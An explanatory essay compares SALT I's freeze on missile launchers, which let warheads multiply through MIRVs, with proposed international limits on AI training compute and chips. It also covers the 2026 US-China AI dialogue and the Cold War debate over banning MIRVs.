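# Arms control and technological change: from SALT I and multiple warheads to limits on AI

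## What an arms limit counts and what an AI limit would count

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, to cap their launchers, the silos and submarine tubes for long-range ballistic missiles. Over the following years, the number of nuclear warheads on those missiles increased severalfold.

This required no cheating, because SALT I did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. Both countries fitted land-based missiles (intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs) and submarine-launched ones (SLBMs) with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), a system that puts several warheads on one missile and aims each at its own target.

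Arms control agreements restrict the weapons that states build, hold or use. Proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence borrow a good deal from them. These proposals would restrict the amount of computation used to train an AI system, the specialised chips used for it, or certain kinds of research. Any such proposal faces the same problem as the limit on launchers in SALT I in 1972, which is that technical progress can change how much capability a number fixed at signing allows.

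### The parts of an agreement

A numerical limit needs a *counted unit*, the thing that the agreement limits and inspectors count, and a *ceiling*, the largest number of units a party may have. Choosing the unit is usually harder than choosing the number. Negotiators care about destructive power, or about whether their own forces would survive a first strike, but nobody can count either directly, so they count a stand-in that the other side can see. A missile silo is large and fixed, and satellites can photograph it during construction, whereas a warhead is hidden under a missile's nose cone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used a different unit, limiting battleships and battlecruisers by their total tonnage.

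*Verification* is how each party checks whether the other is keeping to the ceiling. The least intrusive kind relies on *national technical means*, the satellites, radars and other sensors a state uses to monitor compliance from outside the other's territory. Parties can also exchange data and allow inspections on the ground, which make it possible to count smaller things. Verification has to catch a violation early enough for a state to respond within the *response window*, the period between a rival's secret breach of an agreement and the point when the breach becomes decisive. A yearly count may be good enough if a rival would need three years to turn hidden silos into a decisive advantage, but it is close to useless if the rival would need only three months.

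*Duration* is how long the limits last. The SALT I limits on launchers were to run for five years, while some treaties have no end date. *Signature* shows that governments have settled the text, and customary treaty law obliges a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification and entry into force are pending. *Ratification* is a state's formal consent to be bound, for which an American president needs two thirds of the Senate if the agreement takes the form of a treaty. *Entry into force* is the date on which the agreement becomes legally binding. The gap between signature and entry into force can last a few months or indefinitely. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because several of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. This gap matters a great deal when technology changes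 quickly, because negotiators base their numbers on conditions before signature and the obligation begins some time after.

An *amendment* changes the agreed text. It commonly requires the same consent as the original, including a second round of ratification, so governments rarely attempt one. Drafters who expect technical items or numbers to change can list them in a *technical annex*, a part of the treaty that the parties can alter more easily than the main text.

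### Counted units and capability per unit

The trouble with launchers comes down to one line of arithmetic:

total capability = number of counted units × capability per unit

A ceiling on the number of units does not limit the capability of each unit. Suppose a state has 1,000 launchers, each holding a missile with one warhead, and accepts a ceiling of 1,000 launchers. If it later puts three warheads on every missile, it has 3,000 warheads and still complies. To keep the total within 1,000, the ceiling would have to fall to 333 launchers as the state added the warheads. In general, a ceiling meant to keep total capability constant must fall by the same factor as capability per unit rises.

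A fixed ceiling on the number of units restricts total capability less as each unit improves. If capability per unit doubles every *d* years, then *t* years after signing each unit is 2^(t/d) times as capable as it was at the start. With a doubling time of two years, units are 32 times as capable by the end of a ten-year agreement. With a doubling time of six months, they reach that level after two and a half years. The length of an agreement therefore matters relative to the doubling time, and a five-year term can be short for one technology and far too long for another.

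Negotiators can also try to limit the second factor. The Washington Naval Treaty limited total tonnage and also held each battleship to 35,000 tons and its guns to a calibre of 16 inches. Such limits require each party to know something about the quality of the other's units, which is harder to establish than their number.

Multiplying the number of units by the capability of each is a simplification. Warheads differ in yield and accuracy, so ten small ones are not equivalent to one that is ten times as large. Capability per unit may also reach a physical limit, as it does with missiles, which can lift only so much weight. A ceiling on units is still useful when capability per unit is unrestricted, because without it both could grow, and the total would grow with their product. But the ceiling also gives a state that may not buy more launchers an added reason to spend money on what each launcher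 can deliver.

### The same relation in AI

A current AI *model* is a very large set of numbers, called its parameters. In *training*, a developer runs the model on data and adjusts the parameters to correct its errors. Training consists almost entirely of simple arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or *FLOP*. A model's *training compute* is the total FLOP used to train it. A common rule of thumb puts this at six FLOP for each parameter and each token (a word or a piece of one) of training text, with two used to produce the model's prediction and about four to work out the correction. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If one chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and manages 40 per cent of that in practice, 10,000 chips would finish the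 training in about 17 days.

Training compute looks like a good unit to count because it is a single number, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and large amounts of it require large, conspicuous buildings full of chips. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies or training is banned. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. The SALT I ceiling limited a country's total number of launchers, whereas a compute threshold usually applies to each model separately, so a developer may train any number of models below it.

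The counterpart of the extra warheads is *algorithmic progress*, meaning improvements in method that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers find a better arrangement of the network, or cleaner data, or a training procedure that wastes less, and the next model does as well as the last one on fewer operations. To put hardware and method on one scale, researchers speak of *effective compute*:

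effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Here efficiency is set to 1 in some base year. If an agreement bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP and methods later become four times as efficient, a developer who trains at the limit would have an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in base-year terms. A developer could also reach the effective compute that the limit originally allowed with only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To keep the ban as strict as it was, the parties would have to cut the threshold to a quarter of its original value.

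The analogy is close, but the second factor, algorithmic efficiency, is much vaguer than the number of warheads on a missile. Someone with access to a missile can open the nose cone and count the warheads. Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing models, and the estimate depends on which tasks they compare and at what scale. Effective compute is also an input to capability, and doubling it does not make a model twice as capable in any ordinary sense.

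Some of what makes a model useful comes from computation that a measure of training compute may leave out. After the main phase of training, developers put a model through *post-training*, in which they train it further on selected examples or reward it for solving problems, so that it follows instructions and reasons better. Whether a rule counts these operations depends on how its drafters define training. Running a trained model is called *inference*. A user who lets a model work on a question for an hour instead of a few seconds uses more compute on inference and often gets a better answer, while the training compute stays the same.

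An agreement could also count hardware. *AI chips* are processors built to do many of these operations at once, and a small number of very expensive factories, called *fabs*, make the most advanced ones. Chips and fabs are physical objects, so they are more like launchers than FLOP are. They also have a second factor, which the table shows.

| Counted unit | Capability per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|
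| Launchers | Warheads on each missile | Warheads that a state can deliver |
| Training compute in FLOP | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
| AI chips | Operations per second from each chip | Available computing power |
| Fabs | Output of each fab, in number and quality of chips | Supply of computing power |

The table has no row for a ban on certain research methods, because such a ban has no unit to count. The ban would directly target the second factor, and its parties would need a way to observe what researchers are working on.

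### What the United States and China have agreed

No agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, limits any of these quantities. The two countries have a dialogue and a plan for a communication channel. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese Commerce Ministry's announcement that the first session took place in September 2026, within the regular trade consultations. Xinhua's two-sentence *Urgent* (2026) reports that later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November, and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The American version differs mainly in vocabulary. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced a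 "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

Neither the dialogue nor the channel sets a ceiling or a unit to count, so there is nothing to verify. The White House gave no start date for the channel, and the two sides left open which incidents would justify its use and what they would tell each other, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The nearest Cold War parallel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to install in 1963, nine years before SALT I. The hotline did not limit weapons either. Trump ruled out a slowdown on the day of the announcement. He told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and added,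 "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The second remark bears more directly on verification, since most ways of checking a limit on AI would require some openness.

The record of the November exchange is incomplete. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, outlined plans to compare methods of evaluating advanced models before their release and of preserving human control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not mention whether the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing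 Xinhua, reported that Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* observed that nothing in the Chinese account amounted to a binding agreement on AI.

The most specific result came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major. If the understanding holds, it restricts one use of AI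 without limiting how capable the systems may become.

It is unconfirmed whether the second session of the dialogue proper took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), gave the date as the 27th, evidently of November, and described the preparations. An Associated Press survey of US-China relations in early December, carried by WPXI as *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, covers the leaders' meetings and the dispute over chips but does not mention an AI session. A treaty seems even further off. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

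The firmest restriction on Chinese computing power is a set of unilateral US export controls that keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. The controls originally applied to the chips themselves, and Chinese companies found a way to get the computation without owning the chips. They rented time on them in Southeast Asian data centres and used it to train their models, WPXI reports. In November the United States tightened its rules on that remote access as well.

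## SALT I froze missile launchers while warheads multiplied

SALT I expressly allowed the superpowers to modernise and replace the missiles in their launchers. The new missiles differed from the old ones mainly in that, after their engines stopped, they released several warheads that could be aimed at separate targets. The superpowers did not have to look for a gap in the agreement, as Chinese companies did in the American chip controls.

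### How one missile reaches several targets

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and coasts the rest of the way. *Booster Characteristics*, part of a 1984 background paper from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the flight of a missile built like the American MX, which carried ten warheads. Steam pressure pushes the missile out of its canister. Three rocket stages then burn in turn for about a minute each, and the last drops away at an altitude of about 200 kilometres. This leaves a small vehicle, the *bus*, which carries the ten warheads and is already moving fast enough to reach another continent.

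The bus uses its own small thrusters to adjust its course slightly, releases a warhead, then adjusts its course again and releases the next. This goes on for about 500 seconds, almost until the top of the trajectory. Each warhead sits in a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects it from the heat of the atmosphere, and falls unguided towards a point determined by its speed and direction at release. The thrusters can be small because the warheads still have far to travel. With 20 minutes left to fly, an extra ten metres a second sideways moves the point of impact by roughly ten kilometres. The bus can also release decoys. Its fuel limits the *footprint*, the area within which all of one missile's targets must lie.

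An older design, the multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV), lacked this steering. The missile scattered its warheads in a simple pattern around a single target, as Buchonnet explains in *MIRV* (1976), a formerly secret history from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. The US Navy used MRVs on its Polaris A-3 missile. MIRVs cost more and needed better guidance, but they let one missile attack several separate targets.

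### Why the United States built it

Buchonnet gives two main reasons. American planners expected the Soviet Union to build defences against ballistic missiles, and they had more targets than missiles. Several warheads arriving together could use up a defender's interceptors. Decoys could do this more cheaply, but a good enough radar might distinguish them from real warheads. The list of Soviet military sites kept growing, but Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had capped the number of American missiles because of their cost. Some in the Air Force wanted more missiles with large single warheads, but in Buchonnet's words "the self-imposed ceiling on the total number of missiles left no alternative". The United States had therefore already responded to a limit on launchers by putting more effort into what each one could deliver, several years before it signed such a limit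 with the Soviet Union.

Officials disagreed about which reason came first. Milton Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV* quotes testimony by John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, that the idea arose in 1961–62, when planners counted more aim points than Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird likewise told the Senate in 1969 that funding had begun before anyone knew of the Soviet defences around Moscow. Buchonnet, however, dates proposals for multiple warheads as a way through defences to 1957 and 1958. Both accounts can be right. The Navy's MRV dropped several warheads on one city, which is enough to exhaust its interceptors. One missile can cover several targets only if each warhead is aimed separately.

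Several small warheads could destroy many more targets than one very large warhead, because most of the large warhead's energy falls on the ground around a single target. Leitenberg cites a comparison that the Pentagon official Paul Nitze gave Congress in 1967 between one ten-megaton warhead and ten 50-kiloton warheads. The ten small warheads together have a twentieth of the explosive power, but they would destroy ten times as many airfields or other unprotected military targets, and between 1.2 and 1.7 times as many hardened missile silos.

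The other reason for MIRVs became much weaker the day SALT I was signed, because the accompanying Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each country to two small defensive sites. The United States went ahead with its MIRV programme anyway. Leitenberg quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who recalled of MIRVs that "we did not really consider giving them up".

Herbert York, a physicist and former Pentagon research chief, thought that no administrative decision could have stopped MIRVs. Engineers were already learning to release several satellites from one rocket, and he expected the work to continue despite any barrier. Leitenberg objects that York treated development and deployment as one. Satellite launches might have supplied the technique, but the military had asked for more warheads per missile for its own reasons, and the government then decided to install them. He points out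 that early Soviet probes to Venus used a similar technique, ejecting a second vehicle from one already in orbit, and that this did not lead to a Soviet MIRV. Leitenberg is more convincing on deployment, since York's evidence mostly concerns how engineers learned to build MIRVs.

### What the Interim Agreement froze

In Moscow on 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and an agreement on offensive weapons, the *Interim Agreement* (1972). The Interim Agreement prohibited both countries from starting to build fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July, but they could finish those already under construction. The text gives no number of ICBM launchers for either side. The U.S. Department of Defense's official history, *SALT II*, puts the resulting limits at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union.

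A protocol did set numbers for submarines. The United States could have up to 710 SLBM launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. (The Pentagon history gives 744 for the American launchers, which contradicts the protocol.) To go above 656 launchers, the United States had to dismantle an older launcher for each new one, as did the Soviet Union above 740. These allowances of 54 and 210 additional launchers closely match the number of old ICBMs each side could give up. *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, a set of tables by Norris, Arkin and Cochran from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, lists 54 American Titan II missiles and 209 Soviet SS-7s and SS-8s. The Soviet Union scrapped its old missiles and built more submarine launchers, while the United States kept its Titans and stayed at 656 submarine launchers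 throughout the decade.

The agreement was to last five years unless a fuller one replaced it, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it judged its supreme interests in danger. It entered into force on 3 October 1972. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* records that when the five years ran out, both governments announced that they would keep observing it. Each side checked the other's compliance through national technical means, and both promised not to interfere with those means or deliberately conceal their forces.

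An attempt to ban MIRVs had failed, and the agreement limited neither warheads nor bombers. It also left out mobile ICBMs, although the American delegation declared that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. These omissions help explain why the United States accepted lower ceilings than the Soviet Union. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department account, notes that the Soviet Union was adding some 200 ICBMs a year, while the United States had added no launchers since 1967 and led in warheads and long-range bombers. Congress was still uneasy and asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not set American levels below Soviet ones.

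The negotiators did try to limit what each launcher could deliver. The parties could not convert launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones, and they could not increase silo dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent. Increasing both depth and diameter by 15 per cent enlarges a silo's volume by about half. The two sides also did not agree on what made a missile heavy. The American delegation announced its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union. The Soviet military could therefore replace an SS-11, which usually carried one warhead, with the larger SS-19, which carried six, and the silo would still count as one launcher.

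A 1964 American proposal had gone further, NTI notes, and would have frozen the characteristics of strategic delivery vehicles as well as their number. The Soviet Union, then far behind, rejected it because it would have made Soviet inferiority permanent.

### Launchers and warheads from 1969 to 1986

The figures below, from Norris and colleagues, show forces at the end of each year. The American columns combine ICBMs and SLBMs, while the Soviet columns cover only ICBMs.

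| Year | US missile launchers | US missile warheads | Warheads per launcher | Soviet ICBM launchers | Soviet ICBM warheads | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1.0 | 1,053 | 1,053 | 1.0 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2.4 | 1,547 | 1,547 | 1.0 |
| 1975 | 1,710 | 6,112 | 3.6 | 1,587 | 1,917 | 1.2 |
| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 4.2 | 1,398 | 4,186 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 4.3 | 1,398 | 5,002 | 3.6 |
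| 1986 | 1,645 | 7,797 | 4.7 | 1,398 | 6,420 | 4.6 |

The American launcher count stayed at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs for ten years. In 1969 nearly every missile carried one warhead, though ten Minutemen instead carried radio transmitters for sending launch orders during a nuclear war. From 1970 the Air Force replaced 550 Minutemen with the Minuteman III, which held three warheads, raising the number of land-based warheads to 2,144. Most of the growth was at sea. The Navy replaced much of its Polaris force with Poseidon, a missile carrying about ten small warheads, and submarine warheads rose from 656 to 5,088.

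The Soviet Union followed several years later. Between 1972 and 1980, its ICBM launchers fell from 1,547 to 1,398 as it scrapped the old missiles, while the warheads on its ICBMs more than tripled. Its submarine launchers nearly doubled, from 503 to 990, and their warheads quadrupled to 1,910.

The five-year term did little to protect the balance that the negotiators had struck. The United States already had 3,108 missile warheads by the end of 1971, before the signing, so its lead was evident during the talks. Soviet ICBM warheads rose only from 1,547 to 2,363 by the end of 1977, just after the original term expired. They then more than doubled in three years, while both governments were still voluntarily observing the freeze. As a result, the American lead in warheads per launcher, which had made unequal ceilings tolerable in Washington, narrowed. Counting submarine missiles, the United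 States had 2.4 warheads per launcher to the Soviet Union's 1.0 in 1972, and 4.7 to 4.0 in 1986.

The Defense Department's count was lower, with 9,200 American and 6,000 Soviet strategic warheads, including those on bombers, on 1 January 1980. The tables by Norris and colleagues give 10,800 and 6,571 for the day before. Norris and colleagues explain that the department published only unclassified estimates and that the classified ones were probably higher. They also count more weapons for American bombers and assume that Soviet MIRVed missiles were fully loaded, which nobody outside the Soviet Union knew for certain. Some SS-11s carried three warheads that could not be aimed separately, and the table counts each set of three as one. Counting them individually would raise the Soviet ICBM figure for 1980 to 5,422. The scanned copy also has misread digits in the 1980s figures. For example, one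 table gives 5,420 Soviet ICBM warheads for 1985 and another gives 6,420, but only the higher figure fits that year's total. None of these differences changes the direction or rough size of the increase.

### Why multiple warheads reward striking first

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, with one warhead on every missile. An attacker would aim two warheads at each silo, because some missiles would fail and some warheads would miss. It would use its whole force on 500 silos and have none left for the other 500.

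With ten warheads on each missile, the same attacker can cover five silos with one launch. Leitenberg cites a calculation that a 50-kiloton warhead has a 62 per cent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, provided that half of such warheads land within an eighth of a mile of their target. If the errors are independent, two warheads have a chance of

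1 − 0.38² ≈ 0.86

and five silos attacked in this way would lose 4.3 missiles on average. When those missiles carry ten warheads each, the attacker has spent ten warheads to eliminate 43. It could attack all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve.

Each side can make this calculation about the other. A silo holding ten warheads is a much better target than a silo holding one, and its owner has more reason to launch early in a crisis to avoid losing them. The Pentagon history describes this as a premium for striking first. Building more silos would have spread the risk, and Buchonnet lists having fewer silos to draw enemy fire as the inherent disadvantage of MIRVs.

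The calculation leaves out several factors. When two warheads arrive close together, the explosion of one may destroy the next, an effect known as fratricide. An attacker also cannot find most missile submarines at sea, and by 1979 about 70 per cent of American missile warheads were on submarines. Above all, the result depends on accuracy. James Schlesinger, Defense Secretary from 1973 to 1975, dismissed Poseidon as "not a very good weapon" because its small warheads could not reliably destroy a silo, however many there were. He worried about the greater *throw weight* of Soviet missiles, the load they could carry, which left room for warheads that were both large and numerous.

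The worry predated Soviet MIRVs. Time's *Busload of Megatons* reported Nixon's claim that test warheads from the Soviet SS-9 had landed in a pattern matching the layout of Minuteman silos. His administration was then seeking approval for a missile defence system. Norris and colleagues list the multiple-warhead version of the SS-9 as an MRV system, meaning it could not aim its three warheads separately.

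U.S. officials disagreed about the threat to Minuteman missiles. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that a successful SS-9 strike on them would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", according to the Pentagon history, and the Air Force, which operated Minuteman, considered the danger grossly exaggerated. Civilians in the Secretary of Defense's office were more alarmed. They argued that if the Soviet Union destroyed the Minutemen, a president could retaliate only against cities, which would invite the destruction of American cities.

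### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s, many people in Washington were alarmed about Soviet missiles. Analysts warned that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. The figure of 210 assumes ten warheads on each missile and two aimed at each silo. The analysts argued that until new American missiles arrived in the mid to late 1980s, the country would face a "window of vulnerability" that Moscow could use to apply political pressure even if it never attacked.

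Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), tested this against Soviet records. He used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee, which include missile test results and the strength of different groups of silos. American satellites had counted the silos well, but analysts had to infer the missiles' accuracy and badly overestimated it. They estimated that the improved missiles the Soviet Union began testing in 1977 had a *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads land, of 220 to 280 metres. In the tests it was about 400 metres. Soviet missiles with a CEP of 220 metres entered service only in 1988.

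A difference of 150 metres matters more than it may seem. In the standard approximation, a warhead that destroys a silo from within a distance *r* has a chance of success of

p = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

so the CEP enters as a square. American intelligence estimated in 1981 that two Soviet warheads aimed at a Minuteman silo had a 75 to 80 per cent chance of destroying it. If that figure rested on a CEP of 250 metres, a CEP of 400 would reduce the chance to between 40 and 50 per cent. This rough calculation ignores missile failures, but it points the same way as Podvig's own comparison, which used the actual yields and numbers of missiles. He found that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had ascribed to it ten years earlier. He also writes that it never could have destroyed most of the Minuteman force, which sits awkwardly with the 1991 result. For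 the years when the window was supposed to be open, the two statements agree.

The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, whereas missiles attacking the United States would have flown 8,000 to 9,000. Errors usually grow with distance, so this weakness in the data strengthens his case, if anything.

Soviet silos were also much weaker than Washington believed. American estimates of their resistance ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 pounds per square inch. The archive shows that in 1979 about a quarter of them could withstand 1,500, the highest level reached, and some 40 per cent could withstand no more than 150. The Soviet Union therefore had good reason to fear a first strike too, and Podvig estimates that about 300 of its ICBMs would have been available for retaliation after an American one.

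Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union did not want a first-strike force. He concludes that it put multiple warheads on its missiles mainly to have more warheads available for retaliation, and that it built three different MIRVed ICBMs largely to satisfy rival design bureaus. The country spent money on harder silos, mobile missiles and early-warning radars, while a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy never entered service in those years. This evidence is less conclusive than the test results, because hard silos would also help a country that planned to strike first and then survive the retaliation. Podvig himself says that intentions in this area are harder to judge.

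The planned size of the force is better documented. Around 1970, Soviet planners aimed to have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and planned to hold the number at that level. American intelligence, assuming the Soviet Union would not comply with the later SALT II treaty, predicted about 10,000 by 1988. Norris and colleagues count 6,452 at the end of 1987.

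## Why multiple warheads were left out of SALT I

The dates do not support the common explanation that MIRVs were left out of SALT I because the technology advanced too quickly for the diplomats. The United States first flight-tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), a history based on American archives. The SALT talks did not open until November 1969. By then a House subcommittee had held hearings on MIRVs, President Nixon had discussed a test moratorium with his advisers, and the man he had chosen to lead the American delegation had proposed a ban.

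### Congress and the "point of no return"

In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, urged Nixon to propose to the Soviet Union an immediate moratorium on MIRV testing. In the House, 113 members sponsored or co-sponsored resolutions calling for a mutual freeze on testing and deployment. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs heard 15 witnesses in July and August and published its findings in October as *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969).

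John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the subcommittee that the United States needed MIRVs to get through Soviet missile defences. The warheads of the older MRVs fell so close together, and Soviet interceptors carried such large nuclear charges, that one explosion might destroy several warheads. MIRVs could spread their warheads further apart. Foster considered American MIRVs stabilising because they preserved the ability to retaliate, but thought the Soviet SS-9 destabilising to the extent that it carried MIRVs aimed at American missiles.

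Opponents accepted that MIRVs would work, but argued that existing American missiles could overwhelm the Soviet defences. If those defences grew unexpectedly, they said, the United States would have time for less provocative responses, such as building more submarines or strengthening its silos. They also warned that an agreement which limited missiles but allowed MIRVs would do little to slow the arms race, a fair description of the SALT I agreement Nixon signed nearly three years later.

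The subcommittee was particularly concerned about timing. Each country could observe the other's flight tests from outside its territory, because the missiles fly a long way and release their warheads in space, but it could not observe deployment this way. A missile in a silo might carry one warhead or more than a dozen, and the only sure way to find out was for an inspector to watch the owner remove the missile's shielding. The Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse this, and the subcommittee thought even the United States might be reluctant.

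This difference set a deadline for any ban. A military will not normally rely on a weapon it has not tested, so a test ban would also prevent deployment if it took effect before either side had finished testing. Once one side had tested its MIRVs enough to trust them, it could install them unseen, and the other side would have to assume that it was doing so and respond. The subcommittee called this stage the "point of no return". After it, a test ban would come too late, and the parties could check a deployment ban only through on-site inspection.

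In October 1969 the subcommittee found no firm evidence that either country had reached this point. The American tests were due to end in June 1970, and Foster knew of nobody in the intelligence agencies who thought the Soviet Union had finished its tests. According to Kieninger, the United States had flown only seven Minuteman tests with MIRVs by June 1969 and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. A moratorium that summer would have come before three quarters of the planned Minuteman tests.

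A test ban also had weaknesses. Some witnesses told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the Soviet Union could conceal tests by firing a MIRV missile but releasing only one re-entry vehicle, launching from deep inside its territory, or hiding the warheads in clouds of chaff, which confuses radar. Most of the resolutions' main sponsors agreed that a ban would also have to cover MRV tests, because observers might not be able to tell them from MIRV tests. The subcommittee also wanted side agreements on the form future missile launches could take.

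It urged the administration to give a MIRV freeze high priority in SALT, but advised against passing a resolution, which it feared might hinder negotiations. The Senate was less cautious and voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Brooke that called on the two countries to suspend deployment of all offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The resolution did not bind the president.

### The argument inside the administration

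President Lyndon Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in 1965, but Kieninger writes that by 1968 he and Secretary of State Dean Rusk seemed willing to give it up in a broad agreement. They kept this out of the preparations for the talks because they expected the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to resist. The Chiefs approved the American negotiating position only after the first MIRV test. Days later the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not take place. Raymond Garthoff, who later served on the SALT delegation, believes that Johnson and Rusk would have been prepared to propose a complete ban on both MIRVs and missile defences if the talks had gone ahead.

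Under Nixon, the main advocate of a ban was Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and leader of the delegation. His plan, "Stop Where We Are", would have frozen the number of missile launchers and prohibited missile defences, mobile ICBMs and MIRVs. He reasoned that both countries already had enough missiles to retaliate after an attack, and that if the Soviet Union built no further defences, the United States would not need MIRVs to penetrate them. Two aides to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, came to support the plan. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird also agreed in June 1969 that a MIRV ban would serve American interests, but he reversed himself in September, arguing that the United States could not monitor Soviet missile defences well enough.

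Nixon discussed a moratorium with his senior advisers that June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. He called Smith's plan a propaganda point and a gimmick, but also asked, "Why not stop testing for a year?" General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected that the American MIRVs were not yet satisfactory and that the Soviet ones might be. When Nixon asked why MIRVs were important and whether the purpose was to hit additional targets, Wheeler replied, "Targets." Smith asked whether both countries would be better off with MIRVs in ten years, and answered that both would be worse off.

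Wheeler's answer differed from the one Foster gave the House a few weeks later. Wheeler's helps explain why the ABM Treaty did not end the American programme, since limiting Soviet defences would not reduce the number of targets.

In July Smith made his case to the Review Group, a committee of officials that Kissinger chaired. He said that when an agreement leaves some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and that negotiators might fool themselves into thinking they had accomplished something. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* show that the Pentagon's civilian officials would accept a MIRV ban only under stringent conditions, which they had not yet defined, and that the Joint Chiefs would not accept one under any conditions. Kissinger said that Nixon was willing to consider a moratorium internally but had not committed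 to proposing one.

By October, Nixon was telling Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". Kieninger reports that when the talks opened in Helsinki the following month, Nixon did not allow the American delegation to raise MIRVs or explore Soviet views on them. The Soviet delegation did not raise them either. Smith thought it might have been waiting for Congress and the public to force the Americans to do so.

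### The proposals at Vienna

In March 1970 Nixon asked for four possible negotiating positions. Three of them permitted MIRVs, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*. The fourth combined a MIRV ban with either no missile defences or a defence of each capital only. The American delegation proposed a MIRV ban in Vienna the following month, and the Soviet delegation answered with a different one. The table compares the two proposals with a version that a presidential advisory committee recommended later that year.

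| | American proposal | Soviet proposal | Advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Production | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None | None |

The American proposal would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing a MIRV after the United States had nearly finished testing its own. The United States could have kept producing and storing a proven weapon, ready to install if the agreement collapsed, while the Soviet Union would have had no MIRV it could rely on. The Soviet Union would also have had to admit foreign inspectors to its missile sites.

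The Soviet proposal, by contrast, would have banned the production and deployment of multiple warheads, which the United States could not observe from outside, while allowing flight tests, which it could observe. Soviet engineers could have legally used those tests to catch up. After that, the United States would have had no way of knowing whether the missiles in Soviet silos carried one warhead or several.

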